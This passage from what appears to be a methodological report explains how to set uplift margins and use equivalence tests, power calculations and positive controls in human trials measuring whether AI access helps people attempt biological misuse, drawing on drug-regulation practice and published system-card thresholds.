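The measured outcome should be as close as possible to what would cause harm. Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and AI access raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 75%. The average score across the steps rises 1.5-fold, but the chance of completing the whole task rises 7.6-fold, from 3% to 24%. With a twofold margin, this AI system would pass if the trial measured average score and fail if it measured task completion. Average scores can also overstate the risk, if people gain points on easy steps but still never finish.

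The scale used to measure uplift matters because trial tasks are usually much easier than the real one. Researchers need some participants to succeed, so they might choose a task that 20% of people complete without AI. If 40% complete it with AI, that is a difference of 20 percentage points, a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.67. If only 0.1% of people would succeed at the real task without AI, the trial's implications for that task depend on which of these three figures is the same for both tasks.

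| What carries over | Success at the real task with AI | Extra successes among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.2% | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 0.27% | 1.7 |
| Difference | 20.1% | 200 |

Hardly anyone would believe the last row, but nothing in the trial rules it out. A margin in percentage points therefore makes sense only for the task participants attempted, unless researchers can explain how that task relates to the real task.

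Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of harmful uplift. They argue that this ratio is easy to understand and allows comparisons between tasks scored in different units. Ratios do have these advantages, and they fit naturally into a calculation of harm, but they work poorly near the bottom and top of the scale.

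If the control group averages 25 out of 100, the ratio cannot exceed 4, however good the AI system is. The ratio is infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if people truly cannot do the task unaided, but a small control group can also have no successes by luck. If 2% of people would succeed without AI, a control group of 25 has a 60% chance of having no successes, and a single success in the AI group then raises the flag.

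A margin fixed as an absolute difference becomes too lenient when fewer patients than expected have the event being counted, according to *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*. When the paper recalculated margins from the actual event rates, one trial in four had a different outcome.

The trial by Hong and colleagues would have had this problem with such a margin, because only 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core tasks instead of the planned 18.8%. A margin of 10 percentage points would have meant a 1.5-fold increase at the planned rate and a 2.5-fold increase at the observed one. The upper bound of 6.9 points would have fallen well below that margin, although the data were compatible with a 2.62-fold increase. The cardiovascular review suggests setting both an absolute and a relative margin, and uplift researchers could do the same.

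A ratio also depends on what people in the control group may use. If they can use last year's AI models, the trial measures only what the newest model adds. Five successive models could each raise success 1.4-fold over the one before, and so stay under a twofold margin, while together raising it 5.4-fold. Anthropic avoids this problem in principle by measuring success against the tools available in 2023, when it first published its safety policy. But its control groups use the internet as it is at the time of the trial, which is a slightly different baseline.

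### From uplift to expected harm

The smallest uplift that would matter should come from an estimate of harm. In the invented example below, 1,000 novices and 50 experts try to do something dangerous over some period. The expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds.

| | People who try | Success rate without AI | Expected successes without AI | Uplift | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
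|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 5-fold | 5 | 4 |
| Experts | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 1.5-fold | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The fivefold uplift for novices does more damage than the 1.5-fold uplift for experts, but a fivefold uplift for experts would add 10 expected successes, compared with 4 for novices. A fivefold limit for both groups would therefore be much more permissive for experts. A 1.5-fold limit for both would be strict for novices, allowing them only half an extra expected success.

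The added harm is the uplift minus one, multiplied by the number of successes expected without AI. The margin is therefore one plus the harm a decision-maker will tolerate divided by that number of successes. If the limit is one extra expected success per group, the margin is twofold for novices and 1.4-fold for experts. In percentage points, the margins are 0.1 for novices and 2 for experts. Experts have the smaller margin as a ratio but the larger one in percentage points, so each group needs its own margin on either scale.

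These inputs are very uncertain. Suppose that between 100 and 10,000 novices try, and that their success rate without AI is between 0.01% and 1%. Expected successes without AI then range from 0.01 to 100. The margin that allows one extra success ranges from 101-fold, which would permit almost any uplift, to 1.01-fold, which would permit almost none. An uplift trial does not narrow this range, because it measures only how much AI multiplies the success rate.

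The example also leaves out some things that could matter more than the uplift:

- AI access may encourage more people to try. If the number of novices doubles while their uplift is fivefold, AI adds 9 expected successes instead of 4.
- Successes differ in severity. If an expert's success does four times as much damage as a novice's, the 1.25 extra successes among experts outweigh the 4 among novices.
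- People may try repeatedly, and learn from each failure.

The calculation is still worth doing because biosecurity specialists and intelligence analysts know at least something about how many people try and why they fail, whereas people can argue about whether fivefold is "a lot" without settling anything. The calculation also reveals disagreements that a ratio alone would hide. Two advisers may both support a twofold margin even though one expects ten people a year to try and the other expects ten thousand.

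Because the range is so wide, a team should probably calculate the margin under several sets of assumptions and publish all the resulting margins. If it then picks one of the looser ones, readers can see which assumptions the decision depends on.

### Margins in use

The best-known margins come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested its models. In its trials, participants write a plan or protocol for a biological task, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte grade it with a rubric.

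| Source | Participants | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet card (February 2025) | Novices | An average score of 80% with AI; also 5-fold (significant additional risk) and 2.8-fold (acceptable risk) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 card (May 2025) | Novices | 5-fold, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 (significant additional risk); 2.8-fold (acceptable risk) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card (November 2025) | PhD-level experts | More than 2-fold, or fewer than 25% of possible critical failures |
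| Vaccaro and colleagues (January 2026) | Not specified | 5-fold, given only as an example |

In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic expects significant additional risk from "total uplift ≥ 5× (or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)" and considers the risk acceptable if uplift is 2.8× or less. Both thresholds come from Anthropic's threat analysis. The card's account of the trial doesn't include that analysis, so outsiders can't check how many attackers Anthropic assumed or how often it expected them to succeed.

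Anthropic originally derived the figures for a "real-world" uplift trial, as it explains in the earlier card. It applied a similar threshold to written plans to be conservative, because a real attacker also needs practical skill, materials and persistence. The reasoning is that if AI helps people less in a laboratory than on paper, a limit on paper uplift will trigger too early rather than too late.

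That argument works only if a ratio of scores means much the same as a ratio of success rates. The five-step example shows that it may not, because modest gains in score can go with a large gain in the chance of getting everything right. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, which limits the possible ratio. In the Opus 4 trial the control group averaged 25%, so the highest possible ratio was 4 and no model could have reached the fivefold limit. The 2.8-fold limit was reachable, at a score of 70%.

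The alternative limit of 0.8 is ambiguous, so it does little to define in advance how much uplift would matter. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' average scores, this limit was out of reach as well, because with a control average of 0.25 the difference could be at most 0.75. If it means the average score of the group with AI, like the 80% in the earlier card, the limit corresponds to a ratio of 3.2.

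For experts, Anthropic preregistered a limit of "> 2× uplift on mean scores", or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with AI. A stricter ratio for experts fits the invented example above, but the two limits also address different threats: the novice trials concern people with basic technical backgrounds, while the expert trial concerns help for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic describes crossing the expert limit as an important signal of increasing capabilities, not an unacceptable risk. It calls the limits highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and says it may revise them.

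The limit on critical failures applies only to the performance of the group with AI, not to uplift, so a team of very good virologists could cross it with no help from the model. It may still be a useful warning, because what a well-equipped expert can do matters whatever the cause. But a developer has to compare the groups with and without AI to attribute the danger to its model.

Even the twofold limit corresponds to different scores in trials with different designs. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 expert trial and two in the Opus 4 expert trial. The published scores and ratios imply control averages of about 0.34 in the four-day trial and 0.27 in the two-day trial, so a doubling required scores of about 0.68 and 0.55, respectively.

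Vaccaro and colleagues write that planning should target the smallest effect of safety concern. They give the fivefold figure only as an example, in brackets after "e.g.", and don't derive it. The highest ratio in their own table of past trials is 2.5. Quoting fivefold as the framework's standard gives it more authority than they did.

Anthropic's novice margins are now mainly of historical interest. Its *Transparency Hub* says that Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its category for help with weapons that are not novel, and has deployed the model with matching protections. The open question now concerns CB-2, which MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes as allowing a well-resourced team to replace the extremely specialised expertise behind a novel weapon. "Replace" is harder to express as a margin than "help" because it refers to a level of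 ability rather than an increase. Any trial that informs such a judgement still needs a stated limit for a null result to be useful evidence.

### How drug regulators set limits

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a set margin. To choose the margin, researchers usually start with the existing treatment's benefit over a placebo. If the existing treatment prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients, a margin of 6 would let a drug that does nothing pass. Researchers therefore choose a smaller margin, often a fraction of a cautious estimate of the benefit.

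This reasoning depends on a known benefit, and sometimes the benefit isn't known. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* gives the example of antidepressants, where the standard treatment's advantage over placebo may not be fully established. The paper analyses advice that the European Medicines Agency gave companies in 2008 and 2009. Margins appeared to be the agency's main concern, and it recommended a stricter margin in 40% of its responses about them.

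Companies that wanted their trials to succeed often proposed margins that a regulator found too wide. AI developers have a similar incentive, and usually nobody reviews their margins before the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure preregistration service, with independent review of methods before data collection. Such a service would probably be worth having even if it only challenged margins.

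A closer parallel to uplift is a safety rule for diabetes drugs. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that companies show that a new drug does not cause an "unacceptable increase" in cardiovascular risk, according to *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. That phrase is as vague as "meaningful uplift", but the FDA made it testable by setting numerical thresholds for the ratio of risk with the new drug to risk with the control treatment.

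| Upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | The company has not shown enough for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval is possible, but the company generally has to run a further safety trial afterwards |
| Below 1.3 | No further safety trial is needed |

*Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the limit of 1.8 for approval, and *Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* describes when a company could skip the later trial. The guidance was not legally binding, but it led to many large trials.

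The FDA applied the limits to the top of the interval, not to the estimate. A drug that truly raised risk by 30% would have only a 2.5% chance of getting its upper bound below 1.3. If the FDA had looked only at the estimate, the same drug would have passed half the time. A small trial gave the company no advantage, because it produced a wide interval. With an upper limit on uplift, a developer would likewise need a precise estimate before it could claim safety.

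The two limits reflect how much evidence a company could reasonably collect at each stage. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a company needs about 90 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in its trials for an 80% chance of getting the upper bound below 1.8, and about 460 for the same chance of getting it below 1.3. The rule let useful drugs reach patients on the weaker evidence while companies collected the rest. Uplift trials could also use two limits, a loose one for a restricted release and a strict one for a general release.

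According to *GLP-1RAs in type 2 diabetes*, the FDA also required at least two years of safety data and the inclusion of high-risk patients, such as those with established cardiovascular disease. High-risk patients have more events, which narrows the confidence interval, and a dangerous drug would hurt them most. An uplift trial similarly benefits from participants who sometimes succeed, provided they resemble the people one is worried about.

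Borrowing the FDA's numbers would be a mistake. A limit of 1.3 is acceptable for a diabetes drug partly because the patients who bear the risk also get better blood sugar control. The victims of an attack get no benefit from the attacker's access to AI. The absolute risk of an attack is also harder to estimate. If 2 in 100 patients have a cardiovascular event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 6 extra events per 1,000 patients a year. Doctors can estimate that figure from good records, but nobody has such records for biological attacks.

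The 1.3 limit was not permanent either. According to *DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1RAs*, the FDA's updated 2020 guidance sets a minimum of 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug. This specifies how much evidence a company must gather, but not how much risk the evidence must exclude. The equivalent for uplift studies would be a minimum number of participants, which is easier to agree on than a margin, but a margin would still be needed.

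### Which errors to tolerate

Even with a good margin, a trial can miss an uplift that exists or find one that doesn't. Behavioural science usually puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues want studies of harmful uplift to put more weight on avoiding misses, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power at the 0.05 significance level, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and both corrected and uncorrected p-values in the report.

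*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, applies its threshold of p < 0.005 for novel causal claims, mentioned earlier, to sample size calculations as well. It cites the risk of bad precedents and the many ways researchers in a young field can analyse their data as reasons for the threshold.

The table shows what each proposal requires in a hypothetical trial of one group. The margin is 10 points, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the participants get AI access.

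| Design | Significance level | Power | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | 0.05 | 80% | 126 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.05 | 95% | 208 |
| *Principles and Guidelines*, with the usual power | 0.005 | 80% | 213 |
| Both requirements together | 0.005 | 95% | 317 |

The two proposals need almost the same number of people, but one reduces misses and the other reduces false alarms. If a team can't recruit more people, reducing false alarms means missing more true uplifts. With 126 people, the trial would miss a true uplift of 10 points 20% of the time at the 0.05 level and 50% of the time at the 0.005 level. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests has the same effect as moving to the 0.005 level. If the team did both, it would miss the uplift about 75% of the time.

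Whether to use the stricter threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how plausible the uplift was beforehand. In the trial with 126 people, moving to 0.005 raises the chance of missing a real uplift by 30 percentage points and lowers the chance of falsely reporting that AI helps by 2.25 points. If a real uplift and no uplift are equally likely in advance, the stricter threshold is better only when a false alarm does at least 13 times as much harm as a miss. In misuse research, most people would consider a miss more harmful.

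The threshold of 0.005 is easier to defend when a false alarm has serious consequences or the claim is improbable. A company that advertises a large productivity gain from its AI product should have to meet a high standard, and so should a researcher who has tried many outcomes and found one surprising effect. The guidelines cover all AI trials, and this caution is reasonable for most of them. They also allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, an exemption that makes sense as protection against flukes. But for misuse trials, it means the strict threshold applies to the small trials that lose the most power from it.

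Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misses are worse than false alarms, which suits a decision about releasing a model, but their design gives the two errors equal weight. Trials are commonly designed with a 20% chance of a miss and a 5% chance of a false alarm, while theirs sets both at 5%. A team that thought misses were worse would accept more false alarms than misses. With the same 208 people, accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm (a significance level of 0.10) would halve the chance of a miss to 2.5%.

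High power also gives little reassurance if the margin is large. If 5% of people succeed at a task without AI, a trial needs about 80 people per arm for 95% power to detect a fivefold uplift. That trial would have only about 22% power to detect a doubling, so a developer could meet the framework's requirement using its example figure and still miss a doubling about four times in five. For planning trials where no benchmarks exist, the guidelines suggest an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is 6 to 8 points in the invented trial. That is stricter than a fivefold uplift, but it isn't based on harm either, so it can't serve as a margin.

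Much of the disagreement over thresholds disappears when researchers want to show that a model is safe. In an equivalence test, they start from the hypothesis that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to reject it. A false positive then means declaring a dangerous model safe. If the true uplift were exactly at the margin, a threshold of 0.005 would limit the chance of that error to 0.5%, whereas in an ordinary test the same threshold would make real uplift easier to miss. Both documents recommend equivalence testing for null results, though neither mentions this consequence. A safety team could reasonably use a lenient threshold for raising an alarm and a strict one for declaring a model safe.

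### What a smaller margin costs

The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the sample. Suppose AI access has no effect in the invented trial of one group, and researchers want an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval falls below the margin. They need 126 people for a margin of 10 points, about 500 for 5 points and about 2,000 for 2.5 points. If the AI system helps a little, they need more people, because the true uplift is closer to the margin.

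When the margin is a ratio, the sample size depends on the margin's logarithm. Reducing the margin from fivefold to 2.2-fold halves the logarithm, which quadruples the sample needed. The next table gives the approximate number of people per arm, again assuming that AI has no effect.

| Margin | If 20% succeed without AI | If 5% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 24 | 115 |
| 2.8-fold | 59 | 281 |
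| 2-fold | 131 | 620 |
| 1.4-fold | 554 | 2,632 |

The last two rows use the margins from the expected-harm example, twofold for novices and 1.4-fold for experts. The expert trial needs more than four times as many people as the novice trial, over 1,100 across both arms even on the easier task. Experts are also harder to recruit, so few organisations could run it.

A team in this position can look for a task on which experts succeed more often. If half of them succeed without AI, about 139 people per arm are enough for the 1.4-fold margin, though the result may be less informative about a harder real task. The team can also use the more efficient designs described earlier, such as having each person work both with and without AI. If it widens the margin instead, it should state how much more harm a passing result could miss, in the same terms it used to set the margin. In the invented example,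 widening the margin for experts from 1.4-fold to twofold cuts the trial from about 1,100 people to about 260, but raises the harm that a passing result could miss from 1 extra expected success to 2.5.

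## Showing that uplift is below a limit

Once researchers have set a margin, they can use an equivalence test to show that uplift is below it. They can claim this only if their data reject an uplift as large as the margin, and data from a trial that is too small usually won't.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from the testing of generic drugs. A manufacturer has to show that its version puts neither much more nor much less of the drug into the blood than the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes how to do this with two ordinary t-tests.

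For an uplift trial, let δ be the true uplift, d the observed uplift, SE its standard error and M the margin. The hypothesis that AI access makes a difference of at least M in either direction splits into δ ≥ M and δ ≤ −M.

| Hypothesis to reject | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| δ ≤ −M (AI access lowers scores by at least the margin) | (d + M) / SE |
| δ ≥ M (AI access raises scores by at least the margin) | (M − d) / SE |

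Researchers can claim equivalence if both statistics exceed 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. In small trials they use a slightly higher value from the t distribution.

In the novice half of the invented 120-person trial, each arm has 30 novices and the standard deviation is 20 points. Suppose the novices with AI access score 3 points higher on average. The standard error is 5.2 points, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.56). With a margin of 10 points, the test statistic is 2.52 for a 10-point loss and 1.36 for a 10-point gain, so the researchers can rule out the loss but not the gain. With a margin of 15 points, the statistics are 3.49 and 2.32, so they can rule out both and claim equivalence.

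These two tests don't need a correction for multiple testing. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, because AI access cannot both raise and lower average scores by 10 points. The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis therefore stays below 5%.

Researchers can also do this with a confidence interval, claiming equivalence if the whole 90% interval, here −5.5 to 11.5, lies between −M and M. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at its own end, as the statistical practice review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) states. Using the 95% interval instead makes the test stricter.

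*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives an example from psychology. An earlier experiment had found that people judged others more harshly after seeing organic food. A replication with 184 people found average scores of 5.22 with the food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. The replicators had set a margin of 0.384 points, based on what the original experiment could have detected. Both one-sided tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so the replicators could reject an effect that large in either direction.

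Schuirmann compared his two one-sided tests with the "power approach", which was then standard. Under that approach, a researcher declares two drugs equivalent if the difference between them is not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The power approach declares equivalence if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the more precise study makes the same difference significant. Schuirmann's tests sensibly give the opposite answers. A safety team that reports "no significant uplift, with 80% power to detect our margin" is using the power approach.

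### Testing only the upper side

A generic drug can be too strong or too weak, so both hypotheses need testing. A safety team doesn't need to rule out that AI access makes attackers perform worse, so it can drop the first hypothesis and test only the second. Lakens also describes this one-sided test, and FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the same logic to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

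We can conclude that uplift is below the margin if the upper bound, d + 1.645 × SE, is below the margin. In the invented trial, the upper bound is 3 + 1.645 × 5.2, or 11.6 points. The trial can therefore exclude an uplift of 15 points but not one of 10, even though the estimate is only 3 and the p-value is far from significant.

This bound has a 5% error rate, so if the true uplift equalled the margin, 5% of trials would wrongly pass. The FDA guidance uses 2.5%, which raises the bound in the invented trial to 13.1 points. A report should state which error rate it uses, since with a margin of 12 points this trial would pass at 5% but fail at 2.5%.

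For 80% power, each arm needs 2s²(1.645 + 0.84)²/(M − δ)² people, where s is the standard deviation. The table applies this formula to a margin of 10 points.

| True uplift | People per arm, 5% error rate | People per arm, 2.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 3 | 101 | 129 |
| 5 | 198 | 252 |
| 8 | 1,237 | 1,570 |

The 126 people given earlier for a 10-point margin are the 63 per arm in the first row, which assumes that the AI system has no effect. If the true uplift is 3 points, which is still well below the margin, the trial needs twice as many people. With 30 people per arm, the chance of excluding an uplift of 10 points is 61% if the true uplift is zero and 39% if it is 3 points.

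Testing both sides takes more people. Lakens gives a sample of about 70 per group for a margin of half a standard deviation, which is 10 points here, compared with 50 for the upper side alone. The extra people are worth recruiting only for a two-sided claim, such as the claim that novices and experts benefit equally, since either group could gain more. Showing that their uplifts differ by less than 10 points would take about 550 people, split equally among four cells, assuming the true difference is zero.

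A weakness of the one-sided test is that a very small trial can pass if the AI group happens to do badly. The two-sided test can never pass at a 10-point margin with 21 or fewer people per arm, because the 90% interval is wider than the space between −10 and 10. With ten people per arm, the one-sided test passes if the AI group scores at least 4.7 points lower than the control group, which happens about 30% of the time when AI has no effect. The error rate is still 5%, but readers of such a result should ask why the AI group did so much worse.

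Some published trials are about this small. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies includes an Anthropic trial with eight people per arm. With eight people per arm and the invented trial's standard deviation, the upper bound would be 16 points above the estimate, whatever the estimate was.

### Significance and the margin together

A trial's result may or may not be statistically significant, and in either case its upper bound on uplift may be below the margin. The examples below use a margin of 10 points and the 5% error rate.

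| Significant? | Below the margin? | Example | 95% interval | Upper bound | What researchers can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Uplift of 1, 200 people per arm | −2.9 to 4.9 | 4.3 | Any uplift is smaller than the margin |
| Yes | Yes | Uplift of 6, 200 people per arm | 2.1 to 9.9 | 9.3 | AI helps, but by less than the margin |
| No | No | Uplift of 3, 30 people per arm | −7.1 to 13.1 | 11.5 | Neither that AI helps nor that uplift is below the margin |
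| Yes | No | Uplift of 12, 50 people per arm | 4.2 to 19.8 | 18.6 | AI helps, perhaps by more than the margin |

The first and third rows would have the same headline, "no significant uplift", but only the first should reassure anyone. The second row is better evidence of safety than the third, but its headline would be more alarming, so a developer that published only p-values would look worse for having run the larger trial.

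The fourth row does not show that the uplift exceeds the margin. To claim that, researchers need a lower bound above 10. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* calls this a minimum-effect test. With 50 people per arm, an uplift of 20 points would pass because its lower bound would be 13.4.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for null results, which would change how readers interpret most existing trials. Six of the nine studies in their table have only non-significant results, and the table gives no uplift figure for four of those six. Without an estimate and a standard error, readers cannot tell whether a study belongs in the first row or the third.

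### When nobody succeeds

Suppose the 30 novices with AI access attempt a pass-or-fail task and none passes. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero. Software that uses this formula may print an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 failures don't rule out a true success rate above zero.

A better upper bound is the highest true success rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of 30 failures out of 30. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the upper bound is roughly 10%. When all n people in a trial fail, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound unless n is very small.

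| People with AI access, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success among the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%.

The bound also limits uplift in percentage points, because the increase from AI access cannot exceed the success rate with AI. The ratio between the success rates with and without AI could still be very large. If nobody in either group succeeded, the true rates could be 9% with AI and 0.01% without it, a 900-fold increase.

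In the expected-harm example, the margin for novices was 0.1 percentage points. To show directly that uplift is below that margin, researchers would need about 3,000 people to attempt the real task with AI access and all of them to fail. Nobody is going to run that trial, so researchers have to use an easier stand-in for the task.

### Several groups at once

A trial that reports a bound for each of several groups is more likely to get at least one wrong. If ten independent groups each had a true uplift exactly at the margin, at least one would appear to be below it by chance 40% of the time. A Bonferroni correction corrects for this but raises every upper bound. The table shows the result for a group with an estimate of 3 points and 30 people per arm.

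| Groups | Corrected upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 16.3 |

With ten groups, the trial can no longer exclude an uplift of 15 points. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 also corrected for multiple comparisons, but there the correction made it harder to report that the model helped, and so favoured a reassuring result. Correcting an upper bound raises it, which makes reassurance harder to justify. A team that corrects its tests for uplift but not its upper bounds therefore favours a reassuring result in both cases.

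Whether to correct the bounds for multiple testing depends on the claim. If a developer will make a reassuring claim only when every group's uplift tests below the margin, it can test each group at 5% without a correction. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes this as an intersection-union test and notes that its true error rate can be much lower than 5%. For example, if uplift were exactly at the margin in two independent groups, both would pass only 0.25% of the time.

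Requiring every group to pass reduces statistical power. If each of four independent groups has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is only 41%. Raising that to 80% takes about 85 people per arm in each group instead of 50, assuming the true uplift is zero in all four.

A developer that wants to pick out the groups that passed needs to correct for multiple comparisons. For example, it might give unrestricted access to whichever professions stayed below the margin. If even one profession passed by chance, the developer would give it that access by mistake.

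### Borrowing strength between groups

Small groups of people have wide intervals. A Bayesian model like the one that Hong and colleagues fitted to their five laboratory tasks can use data from the other groups to help estimate each group's result.

In the simplest version, a group's pooled estimate is the average uplift across groups plus w times the difference between the group's own estimate and that average. The weight w is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. When τ is small, the groups' true uplifts are nearly alike, so a group's own result has little effect on its pooled estimate.

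The table assumes that the average uplift is 3 points, that the researchers know this average precisely, and that each group has 30 people per arm. It compares a typical group with one that gained 15 points, perhaps people who already work with AI systems every day.

| Assumed spread between groups (τ) | Upper bound, group with an estimate of 3 | Upper bound, group with an estimate of 15 |
|---|---|---|
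| No borrowing | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| 10 points | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 points | 7.3 | 10.3 |

With τ = 3, borrowing lowers the typical group's bound from 11.5 to 7.3 without adding participants, and the group passes a 10-point margin. But borrowing also lets the unusual group pass a 15-point margin, although its uplift is about 15 when estimated from its own data alone.

If the second group's true uplift were 15 points, a separate test would wrongly put it below 15 in 5% of trials, while the model with τ = 3 would do so in more than 99%. Even if the true uplift were 25 points, the model would put it below 15 in 95% of trials. These results follow from the model's assumptions, under which a group four standard deviations above the average would hardly ever exist. But in misuse research, safety teams are looking for groups that gain far more than the others.

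Analysts usually estimate τ from the data instead of fixing it. This helps because an unusual group makes the estimated spread larger, but with only a handful of groups, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A report that uses borrowing should therefore give the separate bound next to the pooled one. If analysts had reason beforehand to expect one group to differ, such as training or better tools, leaving that group out of the pooling is probably safer.

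### A badly run trial can also pass

The strongest reason to distrust an upper bound on uplift is that participants may not stick to the AI use their group was assigned. Suppose using AI raises a novice's score by 12 points, but half the AI group never uses it and a quarter of the control group secretly uses a chatbot. The expected difference between the groups is then 12 × (0.50 − 0.25), or 3 points. With 101 people per arm, this trial has an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that uplift is below 10 points. With 400 per arm and an estimated difference of 3 points, the upper bound would be 5.3 points, so recruiting more people would make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

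This trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect an effect if there is one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guidance that regulators in Europe, Japan and the US agreed on, points out that a trial demonstrates its assay sensitivity by finding a difference. When a trial finds no difference, its assay sensitivity remains unproven, because either the treatment didn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it did.

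The guidance lists faults that shrink the difference between treatments. Most of them have a close counterpart in uplift trials.

| Fault in a drug trial | Counterpart in an uplift trial | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | Participants rarely use the AI system, or it refuses to help | Logs of prompts and refusals for each person |
| Patients take other medicine that interferes or leaves less to gain | Control participants use an AI system | Supervision, blocked sites, a confidential survey afterwards |
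| Patients would recover anyway | The task is so easy that most people succeed without AI | Success rate of the control group in a pilot |
| Patients cannot respond to the drug | The task is so hard that people fail even with good help | A third group with help that is known to work |
| Patients don't have the disease | "Novices" already know how to do the task | A test before the trial |

Very easy or very hard tasks can hide a large benefit. If AI access triples the odds of success, a task that 50% of people can do without it shows a gain of 25 percentage points. The gain is 3 points on a task that 95% can do, and 4 points on one that 2% can do. With enough participants, a trial would show that uplift is below a margin of 10 percentage points on the second and third tasks, but not on the first.

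Unlike these faults, noisy scoring widens the interval, which makes it harder to show that uplift is below the limit. The 2001 FDA guidance notes that researchers who want to show no difference have a strong reason to reduce noise but a much weaker one to prevent faults that shrink the effect. Likewise, a developer hoping for a low upper bound will gladly pay for a second scorer but may be less eager to teach participants how to get the most out of the model.

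The common problems in uplift trials mostly push the estimate towards zero, which favours the developer. Some faults could instead make uplift look too large, such as forbidding the control group to use ordinary tools or letting graders know who had AI access.

Lakens sees a lasting asymmetry here between showing an effect and showing its absence. Blinding doesn't remove it, because a careless experimenter can spoil the data in every condition without knowing which participants are in which. Openness about materials helps, but he thinks a sceptic's only real option is to repeat the experiment independently. Few outsiders can repeat a trial that takes months and uses sensitive tasks, so the evidence of assay sensitivity has to come mostly from the trial itself.

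### Building in evidence that the trial could have found something

The closest medical parallel to a study of misuse uplift is a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect. The 2001 FDA guidance says that such a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. Detecting the side effect with that treatment shows that the trial can detect it, so not finding it with the new drug is evidence that the new drug does not cause it.

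An uplift trial can do the same by adding a third group that receives help known to work on the harmless stand-in task, such as a human tutor or a partly worked solution. If novices given this help do no better than those with only the internet, the trial can't support a reliable conclusion about the AI system.

The help should raise scores by about as much as the margin, because detecting a 40-point gain from tutoring shows only that the trial can detect very large effects. Detecting a smaller effect takes more people. With 30 people in each group, a comparison of tutored and untutored novices has 80% power to detect an effect of 14.5 points. A team with a margin of 10 points would need about 63 people in each group.

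The positive control also has to suit the group being tested. A tutor who helps novices may not help experts, so a successful control among novices does not show that the trial could have detected uplift among experts.

Another AI model can sometimes serve as the positive control. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, a significant difference. People using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.7 and 1.5 times as high as the control group, but neither difference was significant. The Opus result makes the two Sonnet results more informative because it shows that the task and scoring could detect a 2.5-fold uplift. It doesn't show that the trial could have detected a 1.7-fold uplift, or that the models differ.

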